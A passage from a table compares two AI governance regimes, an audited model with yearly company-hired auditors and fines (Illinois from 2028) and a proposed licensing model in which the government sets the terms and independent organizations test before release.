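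| Audited (Illinois from 2028) | The company, under headings in the statute | The company, on the same terms as in California | An auditor the company hires every year | The plan, the model reports, and a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Licensed (proposed) | The government | The government | Independent organizations, before release | At least whether the model has a licence | The company may not release the model |
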